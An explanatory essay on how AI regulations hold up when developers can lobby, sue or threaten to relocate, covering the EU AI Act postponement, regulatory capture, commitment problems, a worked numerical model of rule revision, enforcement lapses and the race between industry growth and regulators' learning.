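# How AI rules hold up when developers can press to have them changed

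## Who makes AI rules, who can change them, and how developers press for change

The main duties for "high-risk" AI in the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, were due to apply from 2 August 2026. They cover systems used in hiring, credit assessment, education, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. Nine days before they were due to apply, the EU published an amending law that postponed them to 2 December 2027, the National Law Review reported.

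Since 2023, governments and companies have written many rules on AI development, some of them aimed at frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The body that made a rule can usually amend it, delay it, withdraw it or leave it unenforced, and the companies under the rule have the money, staff and technical knowledge to ask for such changes. A revision here means any change in what a rule requires in practice, even if its text stays the same.

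### Who can revise which rule

AI rules differ in how many people or institutions have to agree before one of them changes.

| Kind of rule | Who can revise it | Consents needed |
|---|---|---|
| Company safety policy | The company's own leadership | One |
| US executive order | The president in office | One |
| US agency rule | The agency, after public notice and comment | One, plus the procedure |
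| US state statute | Usually two legislative chambers and the governor | Three; Congress can also displace it |
| US federal statute | House, Senate and president | Three, and in practice often 60 of 100 senators |
| EU regulation | Parliament and the Council of member states | Two, on a proposal from the Commission |

Any sitting president can revoke an executive order. Donald Trump revoked Joe Biden's main order on AI, number 14110, and replaced it with a deregulatory one. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) cites the reversal as a reason not to assume that a government's goals and safety goals will coincide. Agency rules take longer to change. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, describe the usual procedure: the agency publishes a draft, invites written comments from anyone, and must consider them before it issues the final rule. Withdrawing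 a rule generally takes the same steps. A state legislature can repeal its own statute, and Congress can override it, because federal law displaces conflicting state law (known as preemption).

Each further consent a rule-maker needs adds to the procedure, time and reputational risk involved in changing a rule, but the number of consents is only a rough guide to how hard the change will be. An EU regulation is among the harder rules to change, yet the European Parliament (2026) backed the postponement on 16 June and the Council followed on 29 June, a process that Garrigues, a Spanish law firm, described as ending at the very last minute. A law that takes many consents to change can also give a single body some of the power to change it. The amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), allows the Commission to limit some of the AI Act's duties for products where other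 EU safety law gives equivalent protection. Requiring many consents doesn't favour strict rules over lax ones, since a legislature needs the same votes to tighten a law as to loosen it.

A rule can be revised in five ways: amendment, repeal, postponement, override and non-enforcement. An amendment changes what the text requires. Until July 2026, for example, the AI Act required companies that provide or use AI systems to ensure that their staff were literate in AI; now they must take measures that support AI literacy. Repeal removes the rule, as happened to Biden's order. Postponement keeps the duties but delays the application date, the day they start to apply.

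A rule can also lose its effect without any change to its text. A higher authority can override it. If Congress reserved the regulation of frontier AI to the federal government, for example, a Californian statute on the subject would no longer apply, even without a vote in California. Officials can also decline to enforce a rule. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) mentions the current US administration's decision to halt oversight of Meta's alleged misuse of people's financial data for advertising. Non-enforcement is the hardest kind of change to observe, because officials who decline to act often have nothing to publish.

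Revision can also make rules stricter. The same EU regulation that softened the literacy duty added a ban on AI systems that generate sexual images of real people without their consent.

### How developers press for a revision

Pressure is anything a developer can offer or threaten to get a rule changed. Developers can lobby, donate to campaigns, provide expertise, sue, or raise the possibility of moving elsewhere.

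Lobbying is the best-documented way developers press for change, at least in the United States, where companies must disclose what they spend on it. Bloomberg Government's *AI Companies Spend Record Amount on Lobbying* (2026) reports that Washington lobbyists earned almost $130 million from AI-related work in 2025. In the first quarter of 2026, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, Anthropic and OpenAI together employed 307 lobbyists, which Fortune (2026) put at one for every two members of Congress. Meta spent $5.9 million on lobbying in the third quarter, according to Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026). OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million that quarter, 61% more than a year earlier, according to the Project On Government Oversight's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*.

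These sums measure companies' capacity to press for change, but give little indication of which changes they want. A company's disclosed total covers everything it lobbies on, and the Project On Government Oversight notes that some of the companies favour more oversight. Anthropic lobbied on export controls and AI safety standards, among other subjects, in the second quarter of 2026, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). Campaign contributions are larger. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) counts over $180 million from AI developers, executives and investors to political groups ahead of the 2026 midterm elections.

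Expertise differs from other means of influence because officials ask for it. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) points out that policymakers who know they lack expertise turn to those who have it, and in AI these are largely the dominant companies, which have a stake in the answer. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) adds that companies fund and carry out much of the research regulators would draw on, and that calls for more evidence have often served to delay action.

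Companies do not appear to be flooding US federal agencies with technical literature, at least in public comments. Tran and colleagues collected 2,664 substantial public comments on 40 federal AI consultations and extracted the sources cited in each. At equal length, comments from universities, government bodies, civil society groups and trade associations contained 1.7 to 2.4 times as many citations as comments from businesses. Universities cited research articles at about eight times the business rate. However, there is no comparable record of what companies tell officials in private meetings, and citation counts cannot show whose comments changed a rule.

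A company can bypass the rule-maker by asking a court to strike down a rule or suspend it while the case runs. It can also threaten to leave a jurisdiction or withhold a product from it, which requires no formal procedure. The possibility of such a threat can influence rule-makers even before a company makes one. Birhane and colleagues report that German authorities discussed withdrawing laws to stay attractive to technology companies.

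The most detailed account of how such influence works in American AI policy is *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024). It draws on 17 anonymous interviews, each lasting 40 to 60 minutes, conducted in January and February 2024. Two were with congressional staffers (one serving and one former), five with academics and researchers, and ten with people from civil society (six in the United States, three in the EU and one in Britain). The researchers did not approach anyone then affiliated with a company that develops general-purpose models. The interviewer showed participants a table of possible channels of influence and asked what was missing and which channels mattered most at the time, and six stood out.

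| Channel | What it involves | Interviews naming it, of 17 |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Steering which problems and remedies policymakers discuss | 15 |
| Advocacy | Lobbying, private meetings, dinners and briefings | 13 |
| Academic capture | Shaping research through funding and access to computing power | 10 |
| Information management | Withholding facts about models, or releasing only favourable ones | 9 |
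| Status | Benefiting from deference to technical or social standing | 7 |
| Media capture | Influencing press coverage | 7 |

Companies' agenda-setting included telling policymakers that regulation would make the United States lose an AI race with China, and publishing their own safety policies. Interviewees thought these policies, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, could become the starting point for regulation. The former congressional staffer said that companies also prefer to fight over technical details, where they know more than officials do. The experts disagreed about hiring between government and industry, though two of them independently mentioned Cédric O, a former senior French official who joined the AI company Mistral and lobbied for a provision to exempt it from requirements in the AI Act.

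The counts measure how many specialists thought a channel was important, not how far it moved a rule, and the prepared table may have prompted some of the answers. The counts are also out of date. In early 2024, only four interviewees called donations an important channel, and one more expected them to become important. The sums given before the 2026 midterms have confirmed that expectation.

Birhane and colleagues later listed 27 mechanisms by which companies influence or evade regulation and looked for them in 100 news articles, 75 of them Reuters reports from three periods between October 2023 and March 2025. They found 249 instances. Influence over public discussion and knowledge was among the most common categories, which fits the interviews, where agenda-setting was also prominent. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the 25 articles from the researchers' own collection but in only 3% of the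 Reuters sample. This gap suggests that such counts depend heavily on which articles are included, and ordinary news coverage may miss most lobbying. The coding also required judgement, and the two readers of each article chose exactly the same mechanisms for 21 of the 100 articles before discussing their differences. The researchers say they did not try to measure how much capture occurs, and their list does not include litigation.

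### Regulatory capture

Regulatory capture means steering regulation towards the interests of an organised group and away from the public's. Wei and colleagues' definition requires both a policy outcome that goes against the public interest and industry influence that caused it. It is therefore not capture when a company persuades a regulator to fix a badly drafted rule, or when a legislature writes a bad law without industry influence. The definition is hard to apply because people disagree about what the public interest in AI requires. The 17 interviews produced 14 different goals for regulation, from preventing harm to legal certainty. Most interviewees did not think that American AI policy was already captured, though many worried about how much influence the industry had.

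Their more common worry was that developers would obtain weak rules, or none. They described exemptions written for particular companies, duties shifted from the firms that build models to the firms that use them, and self-regulation in place of law. They also feared lax enforcement. One recalled that Facebook had enabled racially targeted housing advertisements, and said some old rules had gone unenforced online for up to ten years because the responsible officials did not understand what was happening.

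The opposite worry is that large developers want strict rules because smaller rivals cannot afford to meet them. In 1971 the economist George Stigler argued that established firms seek regulation as protection from competitors. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, applies a later version of this theory, Bruce Yandle's "Bootleggers and Baptists", to AI. The name refers to bans on Sunday alcohol sales, which Baptists supported on moral grounds and bootleggers supported for profit. In AI, the Baptists are safety advocates, who may be sincere, and the bootleggers are large developers, who gain from compliance costs that burden small firms most. R Street bases its case on this theory and on the strong competition in the AI market, which gives leading firms a motive, but it does not trace any existing AI rule to such an alliance.

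Only three of the interviewees in the 2024 study discussed the use of AI policy to affect competition, and two of them doubted that it mattered. One reasoned that AI companies had yet to commercialise their products successfully, which is no longer true. The other said that regulatory barriers to entry matter little when a single training run costs a billion dollars. That reasoning holds for rivals at the frontier, whose compliance costs are small by comparison, but not for a smaller company covered by a rule designed for the largest ones. The former congressional staffer thought that large companies might want their existing practices written into law, so that they could avoid new spending while competitors had to spend to catch up. The same company can therefore press to loosen one rule and keep another strict.

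### Stable and durable rules

A rule is stable if no available revision would benefit those pressing for it more than granting it would harm the rule-maker. A rule is durable if it keeps serving its purpose over time, which may require changing its details. A rule can have either quality without the other.

Biden's order, the AI Act and a Californian bill of 2024 all singled out powerful models by a measurable characteristic, chiefly the computing power used to train them. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, points to two ways in which such thresholds go wrong. Developers learned to build "reasoning" models, which owe much of their ability to further training after the main run, and many existing thresholds would have missed them although they were plainly at the frontier. And because the frontier keeps moving, a fixed threshold covers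 more models every year, including those of smaller firms that may be unable to comply. If nobody cares enough to press for a change, a threshold like this can stay in force indefinitely after it has stopped being useful.

A rule that requires little of developers also stays in place easily, because no developer will spend money to escape a duty that costs it nothing. A legislature that expects pressure later can therefore avoid it by writing a weak rule at the start.

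## Why a rule that can be reopened is written differently from the start

### The commitment problem

A legislature that expects developers to press for changes faces the commitment problem, which economists know from tax and monetary policy: it is hard to make others believe a promise that one will later have reason to break. *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) illustrates this with houses on a flood plain. Suppose it would be best if nobody built there, but that once houses stand, dams and levees are worth their cost. The government can announce that it will never pay for flood protection, and people who believed the announcement would build elsewhere. But people can predict that the government will protect the houses once they exist, so they build and the government pays. The background paper for Kydland and Prescott's Nobel Prize (2004) calls this a problem of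 time consistency.

The general argument needs only two periods. The government sets a policy in each, and what people do in the first depends partly on the policy they expect in the second. A government planning both periods at the outset would take that effect into account. But by the second period people have already made their first decision, so a government choosing the best policy then has no reason to consider how expectations of it affected them. Its choice matches the original plan only if people ignored the later policy when they first decided, or if a change in that first decision would make no difference to welfare. The problem arises even though Kydland and Prescott's government cares about the whole future and wants what is best for the public, because it has no way to make its successors consider how expectations of their choices affect people today.

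The same difficulty limits what a regulator gains by moving first. In *A Game-Theoretic Framework for AI Governance*, Zhang, Yue and Fang (2022) model regulation as a game in which a leader acts and a follower then responds as best it can. A regulator who leads can choose the rule that draws the most useful response from developers. But if the regulator can act again, developers will respond with that second move in mind.

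Kydland and Prescott's government gives way because doing so has become the best choice, but a government may also give way because somebody makes it worthwhile. Grossman and Helpman (1992), in *Protection For Sale* (final version 1994), treat trade policy as something that interest groups bid for. Each organised industry tells the government how much it will contribute under each possible policy, and the government picks the policy with the highest weighted sum of contributions and general welfare. Goldberg and Maggi (1999), in an empirical test also titled *Protection for Sale*, pointed out that ordinary bargaining leads to the same policies, because the parties choose whichever policy gives them the most to share, however they divide it. One can therefore predict the policy from what each side stands to gain or lose, without knowing what anyone paid.

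### A worked example

The example below combines these two ideas, using hypothetical numbers. A rule-maker overseeing a single developer can adopt a strict rule, a light rule or no rule.

| Rule | Public benefit (B) | Developer's cost (C) |
|---|---|---|
| Strict | 20 | 16 |
| Light | 12 | 5 |
| None | 0 | 0 |

The rule-maker gives each unit of public benefit a weight of w = 0.5, compared with a weight of 1 for whatever the developer offers or threatens. Any revision also costs the rule-maker k = 2 in procedure, time and reputation. The developer will put as much into pressure as the revision would save it. A revision from rule s to rule s′ therefore happens when

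C(s) − C(s′) > w[B(s) − B(s′)] + k

The left side is the developer's saving. The right side is the rule-maker's loss, which is the revision cost plus the public benefit it gives up, weighted by how much it values that benefit.

| Revision | Developer saves | Rule-maker loses | Left to share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict to light | 11 | 0.5 × 8 + 2 = 6 | 5 |
| Strict to none | 16 | 0.5 × 20 + 2 = 12 | 4 |
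| Light to none | 5 | 0.5 × 12 + 2 = 8 | Nothing |

The light rule replaces the strict one. The developer could also afford to press for repeal, but the two sides have more to share if they stop at the light rule. The light rule then holds, because repealing it would save the developer 5 and cost the rule-maker 8.

A rule-maker who foresees all this adopts the light rule at once, which it values at 6 (half of 12). If it started with the strict rule, it would end up with the light one anyway and lose 2 in making the change, leaving 4. An outside observer would see a light rule with no lobbying and no amendments, so counting revisions misses some of the effect of pressure.

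This last step works best when the pressure consists of threats, such as a lawsuit or a move abroad. Offers complicate it, because a legislator who expects campaign money in return for relaxing a rule has a reason to write a strict one first. The temptation is smaller if the rule's writers expect to leave office before the offers arrive.

A higher revision cost would keep the strict rule in place. At k = 7 the rule-maker loses 11 by moving to the light rule, which equals what the developer saves, so the revision no longer happens. Repeal is already ruled out at k = 6. Rule-makers can raise k, for example by requiring a larger majority for changes, but a high k also blocks improvements. Without pressure from a developer, a rule-maker would tighten the light rule into the strict one whenever the gain, 0.5 × 8 = 4, exceeded k. It would do so at k = 2 but not at k = 7.

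The light rule may still be the better outcome. Its benefit minus cost is 7, compared with 4 for the strict rule, so anyone who counts the developer's costs in full would choose it on its merits. But pressure can also defeat a rule that is better by this measure. If the strict rule's benefit were 28, its benefit minus cost would be 12, and pressure would still defeat it because the developer would save 11 from the change while the rule-maker would lose 10.

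### Money already spent

So far the developer's cost has been a single sum, but a company has to spend much of it before it can comply, on things like building test facilities and redesigning products. Suppose that the strict rule's cost of 16 is made up of 10 in up-front spending and 6 for running the system afterwards. For the light rule, the split is 3 and 2.

Once the developer has spent the 10, relaxing the rule doesn't recover it. Moving from the strict rule to the light one now saves the developer only the difference in running costs, 6 − 2 = 4, while the rule-maker still loses 6. Repeal would save the developer 6, but the rule-maker would lose 12. The strict rule now holds, even though the public benefit, the weight the rule-maker gives it and the revision cost haven't changed.

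Böhm (2007), in *Political Insulation and Lobbying*, found a similar effect with subsidies. A subsidy on output leads an industry to build more capacity. Ending the subsidy would then mean bearing the cost of shrinking the industry, so later governments are more willing to keep it and the industry can spend less on lobbying them. Sunk spending therefore protects even an inefficient policy like this subsidy, which a simple cash transfer could replace at less cost.

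An AI rule is weak between its adoption and the date it starts to apply. Legislators leave this gap so that companies have time to prepare, and for the AI Act's high-risk duties it was originally about two years. Early in the gap, companies have spent little. In the example, the developer's first 3 units of spending don't reduce what it would save under the light rule, because that rule would require them too. Each further unit reduces the saving by one, and the strict rule is safe only once the developer has spent 8 of the 10 units.

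Whether the developer spends depends in turn on what it expects. If it expects the strict rule to stand, it prepares, which helps the rule stand. If it expects a relaxation, it spends 3 at most, still has the full saving of 11 to press for, and probably gets the relaxation. Either expectation can prove correct, so a credible rumour of postponement may have some of the same effect as a postponement. Waiting is also the cautious choice for an unsure developer, because one that prepares in full and then sees the rule relaxed has wasted 7.

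Companies that wait to prepare are like the people who built on the flood plain. If many of them aren't ready by the deadline, officials have to extend it, fine the companies, or force products off the market. An extension may well be the best choice by then, even for officials who care only about the public. But if companies can predict the extension, they have less reason to prepare.

Kydland and Prescott's other example, patents, concerns the opposite fear. Once an invention exists, the public would gain if the government withdrew the patent and let everyone use it, but few people would invest in inventions if they expected this. Similarly, a developer can't recover the money it has spent on compliance if the rule-maker later asks for more. Developers who expect a rule to become stricter can therefore also be discouraged from investing, at least in equipment that the stricter version would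 make obsolete.

### When a light rule is worse than none

The light rule in the example does some good, since its benefit is 12 and the benefit of no rule is 0. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, give a reason to doubt that weak rules always do. In their setup, a general-purpose developer builds an AI model with some level of safety and performance. A specialist, such as a company that adapts the model for hospitals, can then raise both levels before selling the product, and the two firms share the revenue. Before either firm acts, the regulator announces a minimum safety level for the developer, the specialist or both. Penalties are strict enough that firms either comply or leave the market.

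The effect appears even in a simple version where safety is the only attribute. Suppose the firms split the revenue equally, revenue equals the product's final safety level, and each firm's cost is the square of the safety it adds. The formulas of Laufer and colleagues then give these results.

| Minimum safety level | Added by developer | Final safety | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
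|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |
| 0.49 for the specialist only | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| 0.5 for the developer, 1 for the specialist | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

A minimum of 0.49 slightly reduces safety from the 0.50 that the unregulated product reaches. The developer knows that the specialist must deliver 0.49 in any case, so it can stop spending on safety and leave all the work to the specialist, which still makes a tiny profit and so stays in the market. With the same numbers, any minimum between 0.375 and 0.5 reduces safety, and one just above 0.375 reduces it by about a quarter.

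Laufer and colleagues prove that in every game of this type with quadratic costs, some weak safety minimum for specialists makes the result less safe than having no rule, provided both firms would invest in safety and performance without regulation. This can't happen if the minimum applies only to the developer, or if it is above the level the market would reach on its own. Some of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed worried about duties moving from the firms that build models to the firms that use them. If a legislature under pressure weakens a strict rule in this way, the result may be less safe than if it had no rule.

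The last row of the table shows why developers might want a binding rule. With suitable minimums for both firms, safety doubles and both earn more. The firms can't achieve this by agreement alone, because once the developer has added 0.50, the specialist earns most by adding only 0.25, bringing safety to 0.75, whatever it promised. The developer knows this, so it doesn't add 0.50. A binding minimum solves this commitment problem, and both firms would be willing to pay something for it. Laufer and colleagues suggest that this may help explain why some companies openly call for regulation.

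The benefit depends on both firms expecting the minimum to last. Laufer and colleagues hold it fixed, but their numbers also indicate who would press for a change if it could be reopened. After the developer adds its 0.50, the specialist would gain about 0.06 if its own minimum were removed, and the developer would lose about 0.13. The developer therefore has more reason to defend the rule than the specialist has to attack it.

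This is one possible motive for a company to ask for regulation, but it may have others, such as burdening smaller rivals. The formal results cover only one developer and one specialist, with no competitors, and they reduce safety to a single number. A developer that had to compete for specialists' business might not be able to shift the whole cost of safety onto them.

### Regulators who stop enforcing

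Letting enforcement lapse requires little of the procedure that makes other revisions difficult, and it may not even require pressure from developers. In *Trust AI Regulation?*, Alalawi, Bova and colleagues (2024) model self-interested regulators, who may be private auditors or public agencies. Users decide whether to trust and adopt AI, developers decide whether to comply with safety rules, and regulators decide whether to enforce them. People in the model tend to copy peers who are doing better.

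In the basic version of the model, regulators receive funding whenever users adopt AI, whether or not anyone enforces the rules. Enforcement has a fixed cost, and punishing a developer costs extra. A regulator is always better off not enforcing, so more regulators stop doing it. Heavier penalties for developers do not help, because the regulator gains nothing from imposing them.

Alalawi and colleagues then add a reward for regulators who catch unsafe developers, which produces cycles in some of their simulations. With the values they use, and with all users trusting AI, regulators benefit from enforcing only while more than a third of developers are breaking the rules, and developers benefit from complying only while more than a third of regulators are enforcing. When violations are common, regulators start to enforce and developers begin to comply. Once there are few violations left to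 catch, regulators stop enforcing. Unsafe development then returns, which gives regulators a reason to enforce again.

Users can break the cycle if they trust AI only when the regulator has a good record, because a regulator who stops enforcing then loses its funding. But this works only if enforcement is cheap. In the simulations, a regulator's funding is worth at most 4. When enforcement costs 0.5, that is enough to keep regulators enforcing even if every developer complies. When it costs 5, the funding can't cover it, and users' caution no longer secures safe development. Alalawi and colleagues think high costs are plausible for frontier AI, where evaluators need expensive computing power and compete with developers for skilled staff.

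These are simulations with chosen values, and a national agency with no peers to copy may behave differently. Users would also need to know when enforcement has lapsed. Still, the model suggests that the worked example leaves out the burden of enforcement. Suppose that non-enforcement carries no procedural burden for the rule-maker, so that k = 0. The light rule still holds, but narrowly, because the developer would save 5 and the rule-maker would lose 6. If enforcing the rule reduces the rule-maker's payoff by more than 1, even the light rule lapses.

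### How far the example depends on its assumptions

The worked example has one developer. With several, each would benefit from a relaxation even if it hadn't pressed for one, so some might leave the effort to others. The rule-maker loses 6 from a relaxation, so the strict rule holds if the companies that do press would save only 5 of the 11. This is probably weak protection in AI, given how many lobbyists the largest companies employ. Disagreement between developers may matter more. A company that has already paid to comply saves little from a relaxation and may want its rivals to pay too.

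The example also leaves out anyone who would press to keep the rule. The strict rule survives if such groups can offer or threaten the equivalent of 5 or more. In Grossman and Helpman's model, rival lobbies bid against each other. Goldberg and Maggi note that in the extreme case, where every industry is organised and every citizen belongs to a lobby, the bids cancel out and the government chooses the policy that is best for society. Real lobbying is less balanced. Skaperdas and Vaidya (2023) argue in *Investing in Influence* that differences in resources and organisation can produce one-sided outcomes, in which policy departs from what the majority wants.

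A rule is especially easy to revise when the people who lose from the revision are unorganised. *Special Interest Groups and Economic Policy* (Grossman and Helpman, 2000) describes this for free-trade agreements. An agreement that creates new trade helps consumers but hurts domestic producers, who fight it. One that only diverts trade from cheaper suppliers elsewhere to the new partners may harm society as a whole, but it passes more easily because it provokes little opposition at home. The public that benefits from AI safety rules is large and mostly unorganised, though safety groups and some developers lobby for stricter rules.

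The weight w = 0.5 is a guess, and the best-known estimate from another field is far higher. Using data on American trade barriers in 1983, Goldberg and Maggi estimated that the government gave general welfare a weight of about 0.98 and contributions about 0.02, a ratio of 49 to 1. The strict rule in the example needs a w of only 1.125 to survive, so on this evidence lobbying would hardly threaten it. But their measure of welfare includes the firms' own incomes. The light rule scores higher on that measure (7 against 4), so a government with these weights would choose the light rule even without lobbying.

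It is also unclear how well the estimate applies to AI. It is based on campaign contributions and leaves out other forms of pressure, such as threats to sue or to leave. Imai, Katayama and Krishna (2006), in *Protection for Sale or Surge Protection?*, questioned whether the usual test of the model can distinguish protection that industries bought from protection that governments gave them when imports surged.

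Rule-makers in the example know exactly how much good each rule does. In reality they learn this slowly, and some revisions correct mistakes. *When Firms Learn to Game the Rules* (2026) simulates a market in which companies learn how close they can go to the legal limit and copy each other's profitable tricks. A regulator who kept adjusting the rule by trial and error reduced the harm, but the rule changed a great deal. Frequent changes also do harm if companies respond by putting off investment.

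A regulator who always adopts the best rule for the moment can also be steered. *Sequential LLM Release Facilitates Manipulation in Regulated Markets* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) uses records of 13 language models bargaining, negotiating and persuading. In one case, two parties, Alice and Bob, each pick a model to bargain for them, and a regulator picks the market rules that give the fairest result. At first Alice gets 0.49 and Bob 0.50. Alice then releases a new model. If the rules stayed the same, Alice would use it and the result would be less fair, so the regulator changes the rules. Under the new rules neither side uses the new model, but Alice gets 0.52 and Bob 0.46. Alice gained because the regulator responded to the threat that the new model would be used.

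Shapira and colleagues compared more than 50,000 such releases. Many helped one side and hurt the other, and in some settings up to about three in ten of these followed the same pattern as Alice's. The pattern became more common when the regulator could ban one model, rising from 25.0% to 40.6% in bargaining games where the regulator wanted fairness. Refusing to revise the rules also has a drawback, because the old rules were no longer the best available after 43% to 53% of releases. The study simulated markets with rules about bargaining, so its results can't be used to estimate how often developers could get safety rules changed in this way.

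Finally, w can change. Grossman and Helpman find that political parties give more weight to general welfare when more voters are well informed and when campaign advertising sways fewer of those who aren't. A serious AI accident could also raise w by making more voters pay attention to AI rules. If w rose to 1.2, the strict rule would hold from the day it was adopted, because revising it would save the developer 11 but lose the rule-maker 11.6. But attention fades, and once w fell back to 0.5, the rule would be open to revision again unless the developer had already spent its up-front money, in which case the rule would survive at any w down to 0.25. A legislature that passes a strict rule after an accident therefore has limited time to get companies to invest in complying with it.

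## How the industry's growth changes what regulators can still do

The worked example keeps the developer's political weight constant, but the AI industry is growing quickly, and growth usually brings influence. In *Regulating AI*, Callander (2025) describes regulating a new technology as a race between policymakers, who are learning which rules the technology needs, and the industry, which is becoming an interest group that can block those rules.

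### Callander's race

Callander, of Stanford's business school, argues that laboratory tests reveal little about how a technology will affect society, so policymakers learn about its harms mostly by watching people use it. But as use spreads, the industry grows and gains political power. By the time policymakers know what the right rule is, they may no longer be able to impose it. They could regulate a familiar technology before its industry grew, but they don't yet know what rules to write for AI.

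Developers could shorten the wait, since they may know more about possible harms than officials do. However, Callander and Li found in a 2024 model that policymakers struggle to get this knowledge from firms that hope to profit from AI, and struggle more when those firms face more competition.

An industry's political power doesn't grow in strict proportion to its sales. Following the economist Mancur Olson, Callander assumes that politicians respond to groups that can deliver votes, whether directly or through donations and organisation. An industry's ability to deliver votes depends on how many people work in it and its supply chain, how sympathetic the public is, how much money it has, and whether its voters live where the electoral system makes their votes count. Callander's example is the cryptocurrency industry, which used the market value of its largest firms to become the biggest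 political contributor of the 2024 US election cycle. This is thin evidence for a general rule, since it concerns one industry and only one of the four sources of power, money.

Growth may also give developers more reason to seek political influence. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of AI supply chains, cites the economist Luigi Zingales, who argued that firms with market power have more ability and more reason to gain political influence, and that this influence further strengthens their market position.

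Early political success can also lock in a technical approach. The first firms in a market are also the first to gain political influence, and they can lobby for technical standards that suit their own approach. A later entrant with a different approach risks having those standards used against it, so it has reason to copy the leaders. Other approaches, including safer ones, may then go unexplored, which leaves a regulator with fewer alternatives to require. The political theorist Langdon Winner argued in 1980, in a passage that *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) quotes, that people have the most choice when a technology is new and lose it as equipment, investment and habits build up around the technology.

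### Adding growth to the worked example

Growth can enter the worked example as a factor g, which multiplies whatever the developer would save. A revision then happens when

g[C(s) − C(s′)] > w[B(s) − B(s′)] + k

At g = 1 the results are the same as before. A young industry has a lower g, and a powerful one a higher g.

| What the developer wants | Weighted saving | Rule-maker's loss | Succeeds once g exceeds |
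|---|---|---|---|
| Relax the strict rule to the light one | 11g | 6 | 0.55 |
| Relax the strict rule, after paying its up-front costs | 4g | 6 | 1.5 |
| Repeal the light rule | 5g | 8 | 1.6 |
| Repeal the light rule, after paying its up-front costs | 2g | 8 | 4 |
| Block a new light rule | 5g | 4 | 0.8 |

The light rule, which was safe in the original example, falls once 5g exceeds 8, or when g passes 1.6.

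The last row shows a rule-maker that waited to adopt its first rule until there was an industry to object. In the original example, it adopted that rule before anyone pressed it. Adopting a first rule now counts as a change, so the revision cost protects the absence of a rule just as it would protect an existing one. Suppose that cost is again 2. The light rule is worth 6 to the rule-maker, so it gains only 4 by adopting it, and a developer with a g above 0.8 can prevent the adoption.

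Suppose g starts at 0.4 and rises by 0.2 a year. The rule-maker then has two years to adopt the light rule. If it does, the rule lasts until the end of the sixth year, or until the eighteenth if the developer has paid its up-front costs. If the rule-maker needs three years to learn that the light rule is worth having, it will be too late to adopt it.

Acting early with too strict a rule can backfire, though. At g = 1.4, a light rule still holds. But if a strict rule is in place and the developer hasn't yet spent anything on it, the two sides would share a gain of 10.4 from repealing it and 9.4 from relaxing it, so they repeal it. The rule-maker is left with no rule because a single revision cost covers the whole change.

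These thresholds depend on the developer's weight growing while the rule's value to the public stays the same. More capable AI may also do more damage, which would make a safety rule more valuable. If the public benefit grew by the same factor as the developer's weight, the light rule would never fall, because 5g is always less than 6g + 2. Callander's race therefore requires the industry's influence to grow faster than the harm the rules prevent.

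### The case for waiting

Waiting can mean delaying the technology or delaying the rules. Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (final version 2024), make a case for delaying the technology. In their model, each sector decides when to switch to a new technology that improves faster than the old one. The new technology may turn out to do more harm than good, and some sectors that have adopted it may then be unable to switch back. People learn about the danger as time passes, and each year without a disaster makes one less likely. This learning doesn't depend on how many sectors have adopted the technology, so adopting it slowly limits the possible damage without slowing the learning.

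Acemoglu and Lensman give an example in which a new technology has a 20% initial chance of being dangerous and half of the sectors that use it cannot switch back. The best path reaches full adoption after about 40 years if the technology grows by 2.6% a year, but takes almost 60 years if it grows by 3.8%, because the potential damage grows faster too. They stress how uncertain these illustrative values are.

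Slow adoption would also slow the growth of the industry's political power. But a government would have to keep the restrictions in place for decades, despite opposition from firms that bear only part of the harm and want to move faster. Acemoglu and Lensman leave out taxes that a government would impose after a disaster, partly because firms might doubt it would impose them, since by then the taxes would no longer change anyone's choice of technology. They don't consider whether taxes imposed before a disaster would survive lobbying.

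Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, reaches a different conclusion by assuming that people learn about harm only through use. In a hypothetical case of this two-period model, AI brings a benefit of 1 in each period but has a 60% chance of also doing damage of 2. Adopting it fully in the first period loses 0.2 on average (1 − 0.6 × 2), but reveals whether the damage is real. Society then drops AI if it is, and otherwise gains 1 in the second period, which adds 0.4 on average. Ignoring discounting, immediate adoption yields an average net gain of 0.2, even though the expected damage exceeded the benefit at the start.

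That result reverses if society can't stop using AI once it has adopted it. Full adoption then loses 0.4 over the two periods, so it is better not to start. Gans treats reversible and irreversible adoption as separate cases, but Callander argues that the industry's growth makes reversible adoption irreversible, because a stronger industry can keep its product in use. In the example, early adoption is worthwhile only if the chance of being unable to remove a harmful AI is below one in three. Gans acknowledges that the model leaves out the concentration of market and political power.

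Both ways of learning probably matter. Gans notes that testing before release works well for drugs and building materials, but a social media algorithm can look harmless in the short term and still change behaviour once it is in wide use. In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) model a firm that learns both by scaling up a technology and by letting time pass. They recommend an adaptive speed limit, which caps how far the firm may scale up in each period and which the regulator adjusts as evidence arrives. They prove that this policy gives society the best worst-case outcome and that, of the policies that do so, it is the only one the regulator would never have reason to abandon.

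The speed limit addresses the kind of commitment problem that Kydland and Prescott described, but not pressure from developers, because the regulator in the model cares only about society and the firm can't lobby for a higher cap. Koh and Sanguanmoo are also wary of acting too soon. They think the 2023 open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4 was premature in hindsight, since by June 2026 stronger systems had not caused significant harm and people had learned a great deal from them.

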